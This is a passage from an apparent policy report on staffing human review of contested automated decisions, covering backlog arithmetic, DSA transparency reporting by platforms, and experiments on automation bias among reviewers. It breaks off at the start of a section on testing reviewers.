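Suppose a faulty update doubles the number of adverse decisions, and review requests rise to 240 a day. The agency's 16 reviewers can finish 128 cases a day. If the agency repairs the fault after five working days, it has a backlog of 560 cases. A new request then waits just over four working days, so the agency still meets its deadline. But its spare capacity is only eight cases a day, so it will need 70 working days to clear the backlog. If the fault lasts 12 working days, the backlog passes 1,280 cases and new requests start to miss the deadline.

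A doubling may be too optimistic, since people are probably more likely to contest a decision that is plainly wrong. But the additional cases have a common cause, so once reviewers have confirmed the fault in a sample, the agency can reverse the whole class of decisions without a 45-minute review of each. It shouldn't uphold decisions in bulk, because a person may have a good argument unrelated to the update.

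Reserve staff shorten the recovery. Four trained people borrowed from other work would clear the 560 cases in 14 working days. They have to be trained before the surge. The agency can schedule system updates for weeks when the reserve staff are available. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating human oversight whenever a system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete.

The agency can also reduce the demand for reviews. The EDPS treats frequent human intervention as a sign that a system has design faults and shouldn't be in production until someone has fixed them. If better software lowered the share of adverse decisions from 15% to 14%, and people contested the same proportion of them, requests would fall from 120 a day to 112, which would save one reviewer's daily work.

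### Specialist languages and skills

A team can have enough reviewers in total but too few who can handle a particular case. Suppose six of the agency's 120 daily requests are in Polish, and only one reviewer reads Polish. She can finish eight a day, so she normally keeps up. If she is away for three weeks, all 90 requests that arrive during her absence will miss the two-week deadline, as will about 30 that arrive after her return, even if her colleagues are free.

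Green describes the same problem with hospital beds. A hospital with 100 general beds can admit a patient to any of them, but if it divides them among ten specialties, patients may wait while beds stand empty. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar conclusion about review queues and propose grouping cases that take a similar time to review. But a reviewer who knows housing law will probably find mistakes that a generalist would miss, so the agency could keep its specialists and train a second person for each rare skill, or arrange for a translator when the only Polish speaker is away.

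Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* come closer to a staffing rule than most laws on automated decisions. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, issued the current version in February 2025. Under the codes, platforms that are large or carry several kinds of risk should set targets for the speed and accuracy of content moderation and provide enough resources to meet them. In doing so, they should consider sudden increases in demand and the languages of their British users. Each platform sets its own targets, so a platform that wants fewer reviewers can set slower targets.

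### What triage can and can't do

Triage means reviewing the most urgent or serious cases first. For appeals, Ofcom recommends that platforms consider how serious the action against the user was, how often the detection software makes mistakes, and the platform's past error rate for that type of decision. A benefits agency might review a stopped rent payment before a disputed €20 deduction.

Triage protects the people whom delay would hurt most, but it adds no capacity. If 40 of the 120 daily requests at the agency with 14 reviewers are urgent, they occupy five reviewers. The other nine can finish 72 of the remaining 80, so the whole shortfall of eight a day falls on ordinary cases. New ordinary requests start to miss the two-week deadline after 90 working days, 50 days sooner than without triage. To stop ordinary cases waiting indefinitely, the agency can raise a case's priority as it ages.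 When Facebook tested such a formula, giving more weight to age led to fewer missed deadlines but made urgent cases wait longer.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the agency triages requests by how confident the software was in its original decisions, with the least confident first, a mistake the software made with high confidence will go to the back of the queue.

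Lykouris and Weng suggest letting queue length influence which cases people check. Their algorithm sends a post to a reviewer when the expected harm of relying on the software exceeds the delay that one more case would cause. This is sensible for checks an organisation chooses to make, but it can't determine who gets a review that the law guarantees, because a long queue would then deny people that right.

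### Slowing the software to match the reviewers

Software can double its output overnight, while hiring and training a reviewer may take months. When volume outgrows capacity, an organisation can therefore slow the software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk. If the load exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The report concerns approval of AI agents' actions, but the same limit would work for contested decisions:

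most automated decisions per day = reviews that staff can finish per day ÷ share of decisions that people contest.

At the agency, people contest 1.2% of all decisions (8% of the 15% that are adverse). Its 14 reviewers can finish 112 reviews a day, enough for about 9,300 automated decisions, but the software now makes 10,000. Hardly anyone contests approvals, so the agency doesn't need to slow them and could instead cap adverse decisions at 1,400 a day, down from 1,500.

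The cap works well when the software stops existing payments, because people keep their money until the agency can review a challenge. It helps new applicants less, because they would wait for a first decision instead of a review, and passing their applications to staff would use the time the agency was trying to save.

A limit based only on the current queue would also stop the software too late. If people typically ask for a review two weeks after a decision, requests will keep arriving for ten working days after the software stops. With 14 reviewers and a surge of 240 requests a day, the queue would grow by another 1,280 cases after the pause, which is enough by itself to break the deadline. The agency should therefore count recent adverse decisions as well as open requests.

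Under this formula, an agency would be allowed to automate more decisions if it made them harder to contest. If the share of adverse decisions that people contest fell from 8% to 4%, the same 14 reviewers would support twice as many decisions. A regulator could close this loophole by fixing the ratio in advance, for example at one reviewer for every 100 adverse decisions a day, regardless of how many are contested. If few were, the reviewers could use the spare time to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

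## Published figures on reviewers, workload and delay

The staffing formula uses the number of incoming requests, the time each review takes and the hours reviewers work. An organisation can find all three in its own records, but a regulator or claimant usually sees none of them. The Digital Services Act comes closest to making companies publish them. The reports it requires cover only content moderation, but they show the results of legally requiring large companies to count their reviewers.

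### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must include the number of user complaints, the grounds for them, the median time the platform took to decide them, and how many decisions it reversed. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. They must also state how many people they dedicate to moderation, broken down by official EU language, and describe these people's qualifications, language skills, training and support.

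Platforms have to include staff who handle complaints in the headcount, but don't have to list them separately. Only these staff carry out human review, because the other moderators mostly make first decisions. A platform with 2,000 moderators could have 1,000 people deciding complaints, or only 20.

Until 2025 each platform chose its own format for transparency reports. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 introduced common templates for data from July 2025. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's first report in the new format, lists 11 files, including one each on appeals, automated means and human resources. The human resources file separates a platform's own moderators from those of outside contractors. This is useful because a contractor paid by the case earns more when its staff work faster. According to Creatives Unite's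 *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the templates also require breakdowns by type of content and member state.

Platforms published the first harmonised reports on the second half of 2025 in February 2026. Most of the services listed in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* published another report in August. The figures can change after publication. Snap, for example, released its first report on 27 February and replaced it with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, but kept the original online.

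### Moderator numbers and thin languages

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, also observed that the company's moderation staff had shrunk significantly since 2024.

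The cut doesn't prove that complaints get less attention, because a platform needs fewer people for first decisions if software makes the easy ones. But the act doesn't let platforms decide complaints solely by automated means, so more automated removals could also mean more work for the people who review complaints. Separate headcounts for first decisions and complaints would show which staff TikTok had cut.

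In a report that predates the common templates, X counted 1,275 moderators, who worked on content from around the world. English was the primary language of 1,117 of them, Spanish of 15, Portuguese of five, and Italian and Bulgarian of one each. A second list, of additional languages, added one person for Polish. Neither list contained anyone for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian and Swedish.

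*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. It found that millions of EU users on smaller platforms such as X write in languages that no moderator covers. According to The Media Leader, the study found similar gaps at LinkedIn and Snapchat, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok covered nearly all official EU languages.

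A moderator who speaks two languages can appear in the counts for both. X listed 71 people with German as an additional language, but they may spend all their time on English posts. The number of people who can review a German complaint is therefore larger than the number who normally do.

### Checking the reports against 630 million records

When a platform restricts a user's content, it generally has to send the Commission a "statement of reasons", which goes into a public database. The database and the new reports use the same categories, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented this as a way to find mismatches between them.

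Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared all 630 million statements that eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025 with the first harmonised reports. The table shows how often platforms acted on their own initiative against breaches of their terms. The two columns should be roughly equal.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
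|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of the gap may be lawful. For example, the act doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, which a platform might still count in its report. That exemption can't explain cases where the database shows more actions than the report. Snapchat attributed nearly 1.8 million actions to notices of illegal content in its database entries, but counted fewer than 3,000 in its report.

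Platforms also gave conflicting accounts of how much they had automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on the posts the same day they appeared. For YouTube adverts, the report and the database agreed closely on the number of actions but differed widely on how many were automated. Many rights to human review, including those outside social media, depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. A company that publishes conflicting answers to that question is unlikely to have a reliable answer for a courier or loan applicant.

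The staff figures also had faults. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 people without specifying their languages or explaining what they did. Meta reported one shared team for Facebook and Instagram, so adding the two platforms' figures counts the same people twice. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also work on content from outside the EU. In X's older report, the table of moderators' years in their current role adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated total.

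Automated checks could catch several of these errors before publication, for instance by confirming that no language count exceeds the total. Trujillo and colleagues recommend making such checks mandatory and defining partly and fully automated decisions more clearly.

Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a *recall* of 52%, meaning that its software found about half of the content it should have found. Both figures can be true, mainly because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 others. It makes 502 mistakes, so it classifies about 99.95% of posts correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for adverts, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

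The comparison can't show which source is right or detect actions that a platform left out of both, but it revealed problems that weren't visible in either source alone. On 2 December 2026, the Commission discussed the database and the reports with the largest platforms and national regulators, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

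### Reporting without a target

A regulator may have nothing to enforce even when a published figure is correct. In the theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all of Meta, ask what evidence could show that a platform had missed its own accuracy standard.

Suppose software removes a million posts, and the platform later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. By the platform's own judgment, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If it had promised that no more than 3% would be wrong, it broke that promise. Mistakes that nobody appealed can only raise the error rate, so 4.7% is a valid minimum even if people who appeal aren't typical.

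Some reversals may themselves be unjustified, for example if the platform restored a post out of goodwill. The promise is therefore broken if

(1 − share of unjustified reversals) × reversals ÷ removals > promised error rate.

In the example, the conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. The reversals must also come from the same million removals. If the platform counts every reversal it made in March, including those of posts removed in January, the result is invalid.

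This test can show that a platform failed but not that it succeeded, since a platform that rejected every appeal would pass. The European Commission reports 165 million appealed decisions since the act began to apply, so the test has plenty of data. But it lacks a target to compare results against, because the act requires platforms to disclose the accuracy they achieved but not to declare a target beforehand.

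The act does not define accuracy either. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could calculate its accuracy from complaints, in which case complaints could never contradict the figure. X's older report came close to this by using the number of appeals, and the number that succeeded, to represent its possible error rate. X would look more accurate on that measure if it granted fewer appeals.

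Delay figures have the same problem. If a platform's median time to decide complaints rises from two days to 20, its report will show the increase, but the platform won't have missed a deadline because it never set one. If it had said it would answer 95% of complaints within 14 days, a count of late answers would be enough to prove a failure.

Platforms would be tempted to set themselves easy targets. Under the paper's proposal, they would have to publish the target that managers actually use and give reasons whenever they change it. Where a law sets a deadline, as the Platform Work Directive does, the punctuality target can't be looser than that deadline.

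### What a headcount leaves out

The required figures don't show how many cases a moderator handles or how long each one takes, and outsiders can't reliably calculate the workload. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators in the second half of 2025, when it reported 258.7 million actions on its own initiative. If moderators took all of them, each took about 560 a day over roughly 125 working days. But TikTok marked 91% of its database entries as fully automated. If the same share applies to its report, moderators took about 23 million of the actions, or about 50 a day each. Both estimates exclude complaints and posts that a moderator examined and left online.

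A headcount is also a poor measure of hours. For example, two platforms could each report 1,000 moderators. If those at the first all work 30 productive hours a week on EU content, the total is 30,000 hours. If those at the second work 20 hours a week and spend a fifth of that time on EU content, the total is 4,000.

Total headcount also doesn't show how experienced reviewers are. Article 42 requires platforms to report moderators' qualifications, and X's older report included their time in the role as part of this. It listed 422 people, nearly a third, with less than a year in the role. New reviewers are slower and need supervision, so a platform that replaces a third of its staff every year has less capacity than one with the same headcount and lower turnover.

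Median times can mislead because they normally count only complaints that have been decided. If a platform receives 1,000 complaints, answers the 600 easiest within a day and leaves the other 400 unopened, its median is one day or less. Automatic messages can also lower a median. X reported a median of zero hours for confirming receipt of orders from law enforcement because it acknowledged them automatically. It separately reported median times for dealing with removal orders, which ranged from 5.7 to 46.8 hours depending on the country and the type of content.

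### Similar duties for other decisions

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. It requires capacity more directly than the Digital Services Act does. Platforms must give their evaluation results to workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for them, but the public doesn't see the numbers.

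The directive doesn't define "sufficient", and a platform might argue that the word covers only general oversight, not the staff who answer couriers' requests for review under Article 11. National laws could deal with both points by presuming that resources are insufficient if, say, more than 5% of replies miss the two-week limit in any quarter. To rebut the presumption, the platform would have to show its reviewer hours and the number of requests. Authorities would also need the review times, in case the platform met the limit by rushing reviews.

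In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. People can learn from these inventories that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge it, but the inventories don't report reviewer capacity. For 2024, under an earlier memorandum, the inventory form included a question about whether people could appeal an AI system's result, and an agency could truthfully answer yes even if it had two reviewers and a year-long backlog.

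The White House's 2022 blueprint went further on delay than any of these texts. It called on organisations to publish mean and maximum waiting times and the number of repeated requests. The maximum shows forgotten cases that don't appear in a median, though one unusual case can distort it. Repeated requests could be a sign that reviewers were closing cases without dealing with the complaint. US health insurers have to publish response times, but they don't have to publish anything about the staff who make the decisions.

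### A minimal capacity report

The table uses invented figures to apply these lessons to the benefits agency that receives 120 requests for review each working day and has 15 reviewers at work. It covers a quarter of 60 working days.

| Field | Example | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, and a target fixed in advance | 14 days, for 95% of requests | What counts as a failure |
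| Requests received, by type of decision | 7,200 | Whether demand is growing |
| Of these, answered on time, answered late, and still open after the deadline | 6,980, 150 and 70 | 96.9% were on time |
| Average number of open requests, and average working days to answer | 720 and 6 | 120 × 6 = 720, so the figures agree |
| Reviews finished, and reviewer hours spent on them | 7,200 and 5,400 | 45 minutes per review |
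| Full-time reviewers at work, own staff and contractors | 11 and 4 | Six hours of review each per day |
| Reviewers for each language or specialism | Polish: 1 | One absence would stop these reviews |
| Median minutes when upholding and when changing a decision | 38 and 55 | Whether staff spend less time on refusals |
| Decisions upheld, decisions changed, and requests withdrawn | 4,900, 2,100 and 200 | Whether many cases end without a decision |

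The third row tracks every request that arrived during the quarter until its deadline has passed, so the agency can't improve its punctuality figure by leaving difficult requests unopened. The agency would therefore have to wait at least two weeks after the quarter ended to publish the report.

Reviewer hours would be the best single staffing figure for the agency to publish. If the agency halved the time spent on each review, its headcount and punctuality could stay the same, but its reviewer hours would fall to 2,700 unless it took on more cases.

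The most obvious objection is that compiling these figures takes staff time. Most of them come from dates that a case management system already stores. Reviewer hours are harder to compile because staff must separate reviews from their other work. Even if the report took an analyst a week each quarter, that would be 40 hours against 5,400 hours of reviewing. The objection is much stronger for a landlord who reviews three refusals a year. A law could require publication only above a certain number of adverse decisions and let smaller deployers keep simple records for the regulator.

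TikTok and Meta have published reviewer headcounts for years despite fierce competition, so businesses have a weaker case for calling these numbers a trade secret, even though competitors could use them to estimate costs. The risk of abuse is a stronger objection. A fraud ring that learned that an agency had one Polish-speaking reviewer could flood her with requests, and publishing a count of one may also identify her. The Digital Services Act lets platforms leave confidential or security-sensitive details out of the public versions of risk assessments and audits, while regulators receive everything. A capacity report could treat small teams the same way by printing "fewer than five". It should still print zero, so that someone who needs a Polish-speaking reviewer knows there isn't one.

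Managers could also manipulate the published figures, for example by closing awkward requests as withdrawn or crediting reviewers with hours they spent answering phones. Comparing the figures with one another makes this harder to hide. Extra hours raise the apparent time per review, which then has to match the times in the case files, and a large number of withdrawals would show up in the last row. An agency that falsified everything consistently would still pass these checks, so someone from outside has to compare a sample of the published numbers with the files.

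## Whether human review corrects errors

The invented capacity report for the benefits agency shows that reviewers changed 2,100 decisions in a quarter. Neither it nor real published figures show whether reviewers changed the right decisions.

The largest count comes from online platforms. In two years under the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

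Outside reviewers can disagree with platforms in most of the disputes they examine. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 shows that it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 disputes in which it could examine the content.

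### What a reversal rate measures

Neither percentage shows how often the original decisions were wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest. Suppose software refuses 10,000 benefit claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If people contest 30% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones, reviewers receive 300 wrong refusals and 180 correct ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 300 of these 480, or 62.5%, although only 10% of refusals were wrong. The other 700 wrong refusals would stand because nobody contested them. Similarly, Medicare Advantage insurers overturn most of the denials they reconsider, but patients appeal only about one in nine denials.

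A reversal rate doesn't measure the reviewers' accuracy either. Here are two ways of deciding the same 480 cases:

| | Cautious reviewer | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed, out of 300 | 240 | 150 |
| Correct refusals reversed, out of 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Cases decided correctly | 88% | 50% |

The Appeals Centre's 59% depends heavily on who complained and about what. More than 2,100 of the disputes it examined were about posts that a platform had left online after someone reported them. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought over 1,000 of these disputes and had good reason to pick clear violations. The centre overturned 68% of the decisions they challenged. It examined fewer than 150 account suspensions, the cases most like the courier's, and overturned 35%.

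If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. Including these defaults, 88% of its decisions went against the platforms, but in most of those nobody had examined whether the platform was right. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms, so a user who won by default could still be locked out.

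The reviewer can also be wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "benefits roulette", in which the outcome of a claim may depend more on who decides it than on the facts. Where this happens, a reversal may show only that the second official would have decided differently from the start. Measuring accuracy requires cases with known correct answers, which experiments can provide.

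### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Psychologists had studied automation bias for decades, first in aviation, before laws began to rely on human oversight of algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compared that research with 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of the three approaches requires.

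He argues that agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging somebody else's prediction can be harder than making one's own. People accept too many of the software's outputs in some settings and reject too many in others. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explaining the software's output didn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

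Ben Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad software look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show through experiments that staff could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm. Officials who trusted an algorithm only on condition that staff often overrode it would have to improve or abandon it.

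### Newer experiments on automation bias

Recent experiments mostly support the claim that people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules and was asked not to look anything up. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to receive a chatbot's suggestions, and they decided in advance how many of those suggestions would be wrong.

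Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. But on a harder set of 35 questions, wrong chatbot suggestions cut their accuracy by 18 percentage points from the 38% they scored without a chatbot. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot barely correlated with its actual quality (0.04).

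The chatbot made caseworkers more accurate on average but also caused mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. The best chatbots alone would have scored about 20 points higher than the people using them. Caseworkers might have done better with a rulebook and more than the typical 37 seconds per question, but real reviewers don't always have either.

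In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose which job candidates to interview, in 1,526 rounds. They had four minutes per round to read five CVs and pick three. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job 13% more often. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the software without choosing a clearly weaker candidate, which may have made the effect larger than it would be in real hiring.

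In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that the fair version reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Choosing fairer software thus reduced bias where human oversight had not, which supports Ben Green's emphasis on the decision to adopt a system.

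Other research suggests that experts show less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and who earn more by finishing quickly. Three studies of experts doing realistic work did find automation bias, but it was much weaker.

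Experienced people can still make mistakes when they stop paying attention. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting, describes earlier evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using higher-quality AI.

### Time pressure and anchoring

A machine's answer can pull a person's judgement towards it even when the person doesn't simply accept it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a common measure of it is

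weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor first estimates 40%, the software suggests 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight given to the software's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied anchoring among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's prediction. They worked under time pressure on half the images in each round. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgement. In a statistical model related to the formula above, the AI's prediction had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first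 estimate.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. The sample is small, and everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the overall improvement. Still, the result suggests that only counting a hurried reviewer's mistakes could miss part of the harm. For example, a benefits reviewer under pressure might make the same number of errors but misjudge a claimant's income by €400 instead of €100.

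Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming it. Awareness is probably not enough to prevent it, since Ben Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

### A case where people and software did better together

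The best evidence that human judgement can add something comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 at an American agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

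Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom they had previously investigated at unusually high rates.

The random comparison shows that the software helped the social workers. The evidence that the social workers also improved on the software is less certain, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate that group's results, and concluded that social workers using the score would probably have done better than the software alone.

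The score used past records, while the social workers also knew what the latest caller had alleged. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score led them to consider information it didn't contain, such as recent changes in a family. The food stamp caseworkers had no comparable information, so they could only check the chatbot's answer against their own memory.

### Which findings carry over to review on request

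All these experiments resemble human approval before a decision takes effect. Ben Green also defines oversight as judgement "at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision", but he extends his conclusion to reviews that people request afterwards, arguing that someone who is bad at judging an algorithm's output will also be bad at overriding it. He adds that such reviews can be slow and put the burden on people already harmed.

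The burden and the delay are real, but how people approve automated decisions is weaker evidence of how they review contested ones. Someone approving decisions must find a few mistakes among many sound results. In the earlier example, 10% of all refusals were wrong, but 62.5% of the contested ones were. A reviewer who expects to find mistakes is less likely to stop paying attention. The claimant can also explain what went wrong and send a payslip the software never had, which gives the reviewer the same kind of advantage that the social workers had.

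Anchoring probably carries over. The reviewer still sees a refusal, and it now has the organisation's authority behind it. An organisation could reduce this by hiding the software's result until the reviewer has read the claimant's evidence and recorded a provisional answer. Ben Green cites experiments in which asking people to decide first improved their use of algorithms. Hiding the result also works for human approval, although it removes most of the time saved by using software.

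Human review does not make up for a reviewer's ignorance of the rules. A claimant's new payslip won't help if the reviewer doesn't know which income counts. On the hardest food stamp questions, unaided caseworkers were right only 22% of the time.

Discrimination may be the hardest fault for an individual review to correct. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the candidates were so similar that no single choice between them looked unreasonable. A rejected applicant and her reviewer see only one rejection. Only someone comparing many decisions could find a pattern of discrimination, so a right to individual review can't replace testing the software for bias.

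The effect of time pressure is harder to apply to review deadlines. The pathologists had to hurry on each image, whereas a reviewer with a two-week deadline and few cases has plenty of time. A reviewer with 200 cases a day would have to hurry on each one, much as the pathologists did.

### What appeals do besides correcting one case

Even a mediocre review can be useful, because it can force an organisation to give reasons. A courier who learns that the platform confused her with someone else can take that to a regulator or a court. The review also lets her submit evidence that nobody asked for before the decision. The EDPS lists feedback from affected people among its practical measures for effective oversight.

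Appeals can also reveal faults that tests before launch would not have found. The Slovak group digiQ sent the Appeals Centre posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others and that the platforms' automated filters had missed or never checked. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it examined, and it passed examples to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. A selected sample like this can reveal a serious weakness in how a filter handles Slovak, but not how common such posts are.

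Finding a fault may do little good if the organisation ignores it. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Robodebt continued for more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled against its method. Ben Green fears that agencies may even cite the right of appeal to defend faulty software.

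These reasons support connecting appeals to stop powers, but not abolishing appeals. The institutional oversight he proposes would have prevented Robodebt if it had exposed the flaw in averaging before launch. It probably wouldn't have prevented the housing benefit software from double-counting wages after an update, because that fault didn't exist when the city approved the system. Overrides on appeal would have been among the first signs of the fault. An agency needs both kinds of oversight, and can use the records from one as evidence in the other.

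### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments varied a legal deadline, a reviewer's daily caseload or whether an organisation published its staffing. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective human oversight "are yet to be understood". A reviewer with 45 minutes per case plausibly makes fewer mistakes than one with 21, but nobody knows how many fewer, or at what point extra time stops helping. Nobody knows whether publishing reviewer numbers leads organisations to hire more reviewers, or whether those reviewers decide more accurately.

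Comparing results before and after a new rule could give the wrong answer about its effect. Magesh and colleagues gave officials at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency an AI tool that drafted questions for claimants and employers. The questions were much better than those in the agency's old files, and the officials who used the tool liked it. But officials working without it in the same trial did equally well and took no longer. If the researchers had compared the tool only with past work, they would have credited it with an improvement it didn't cause.

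Among the new US health insurance deadlines, the seven-day limit covers Medicare Advantage plans but not plans on the federal marketplace. Researchers could therefore make a partial comparison of how denial and reversal rates change in the two groups, but neither rate shows whether the insurers' decisions were correct.

A benefits agency could measure reviewers' accuracy directly. It could randomly assign some reviewers 12 cases a day and others 24, then ask experts to decide the same files without seeing the software's result or the reviewer's. If the heavier workload lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%, about 700 files in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency that receives 120 requests a day would collect those 1,400 files in 12 working days, and the experts would need about 1,050 hours at 45 minutes a file. Checking a sample of uncontested decisions, or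 planting test cases with known answers, would also show errors that appeals had missed.

Testing the effect of publishing capacity figures would need a different trial, because an agency can't publish them for only half its claimants. A government that planned to require capacity reports from 60 agencies could choose 30 at random to start a year early and have experts check a sample of decisions from all 60.

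## How compliance is checked and enforced

Experiments can show whether human review tends to work, but a regulator has to establish whether a particular organisation complied with the law. An inspector can check a review deadline from the dates in the organisation's records, and should ask some claimants for their own copies in case somebody altered those records. The dates are enough to show whether the review was on time, but not whether the reviewer paid attention.

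Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether a person is able to override the software. The output doesn't show this, because a careful reviewer and an inattentive one will both confirm a sound decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI oversight, describes this problem. Regulators can see procedures, such as training certificates and staff rotas, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers these a poor substitute. The paper cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

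### Tests of what reviewers do

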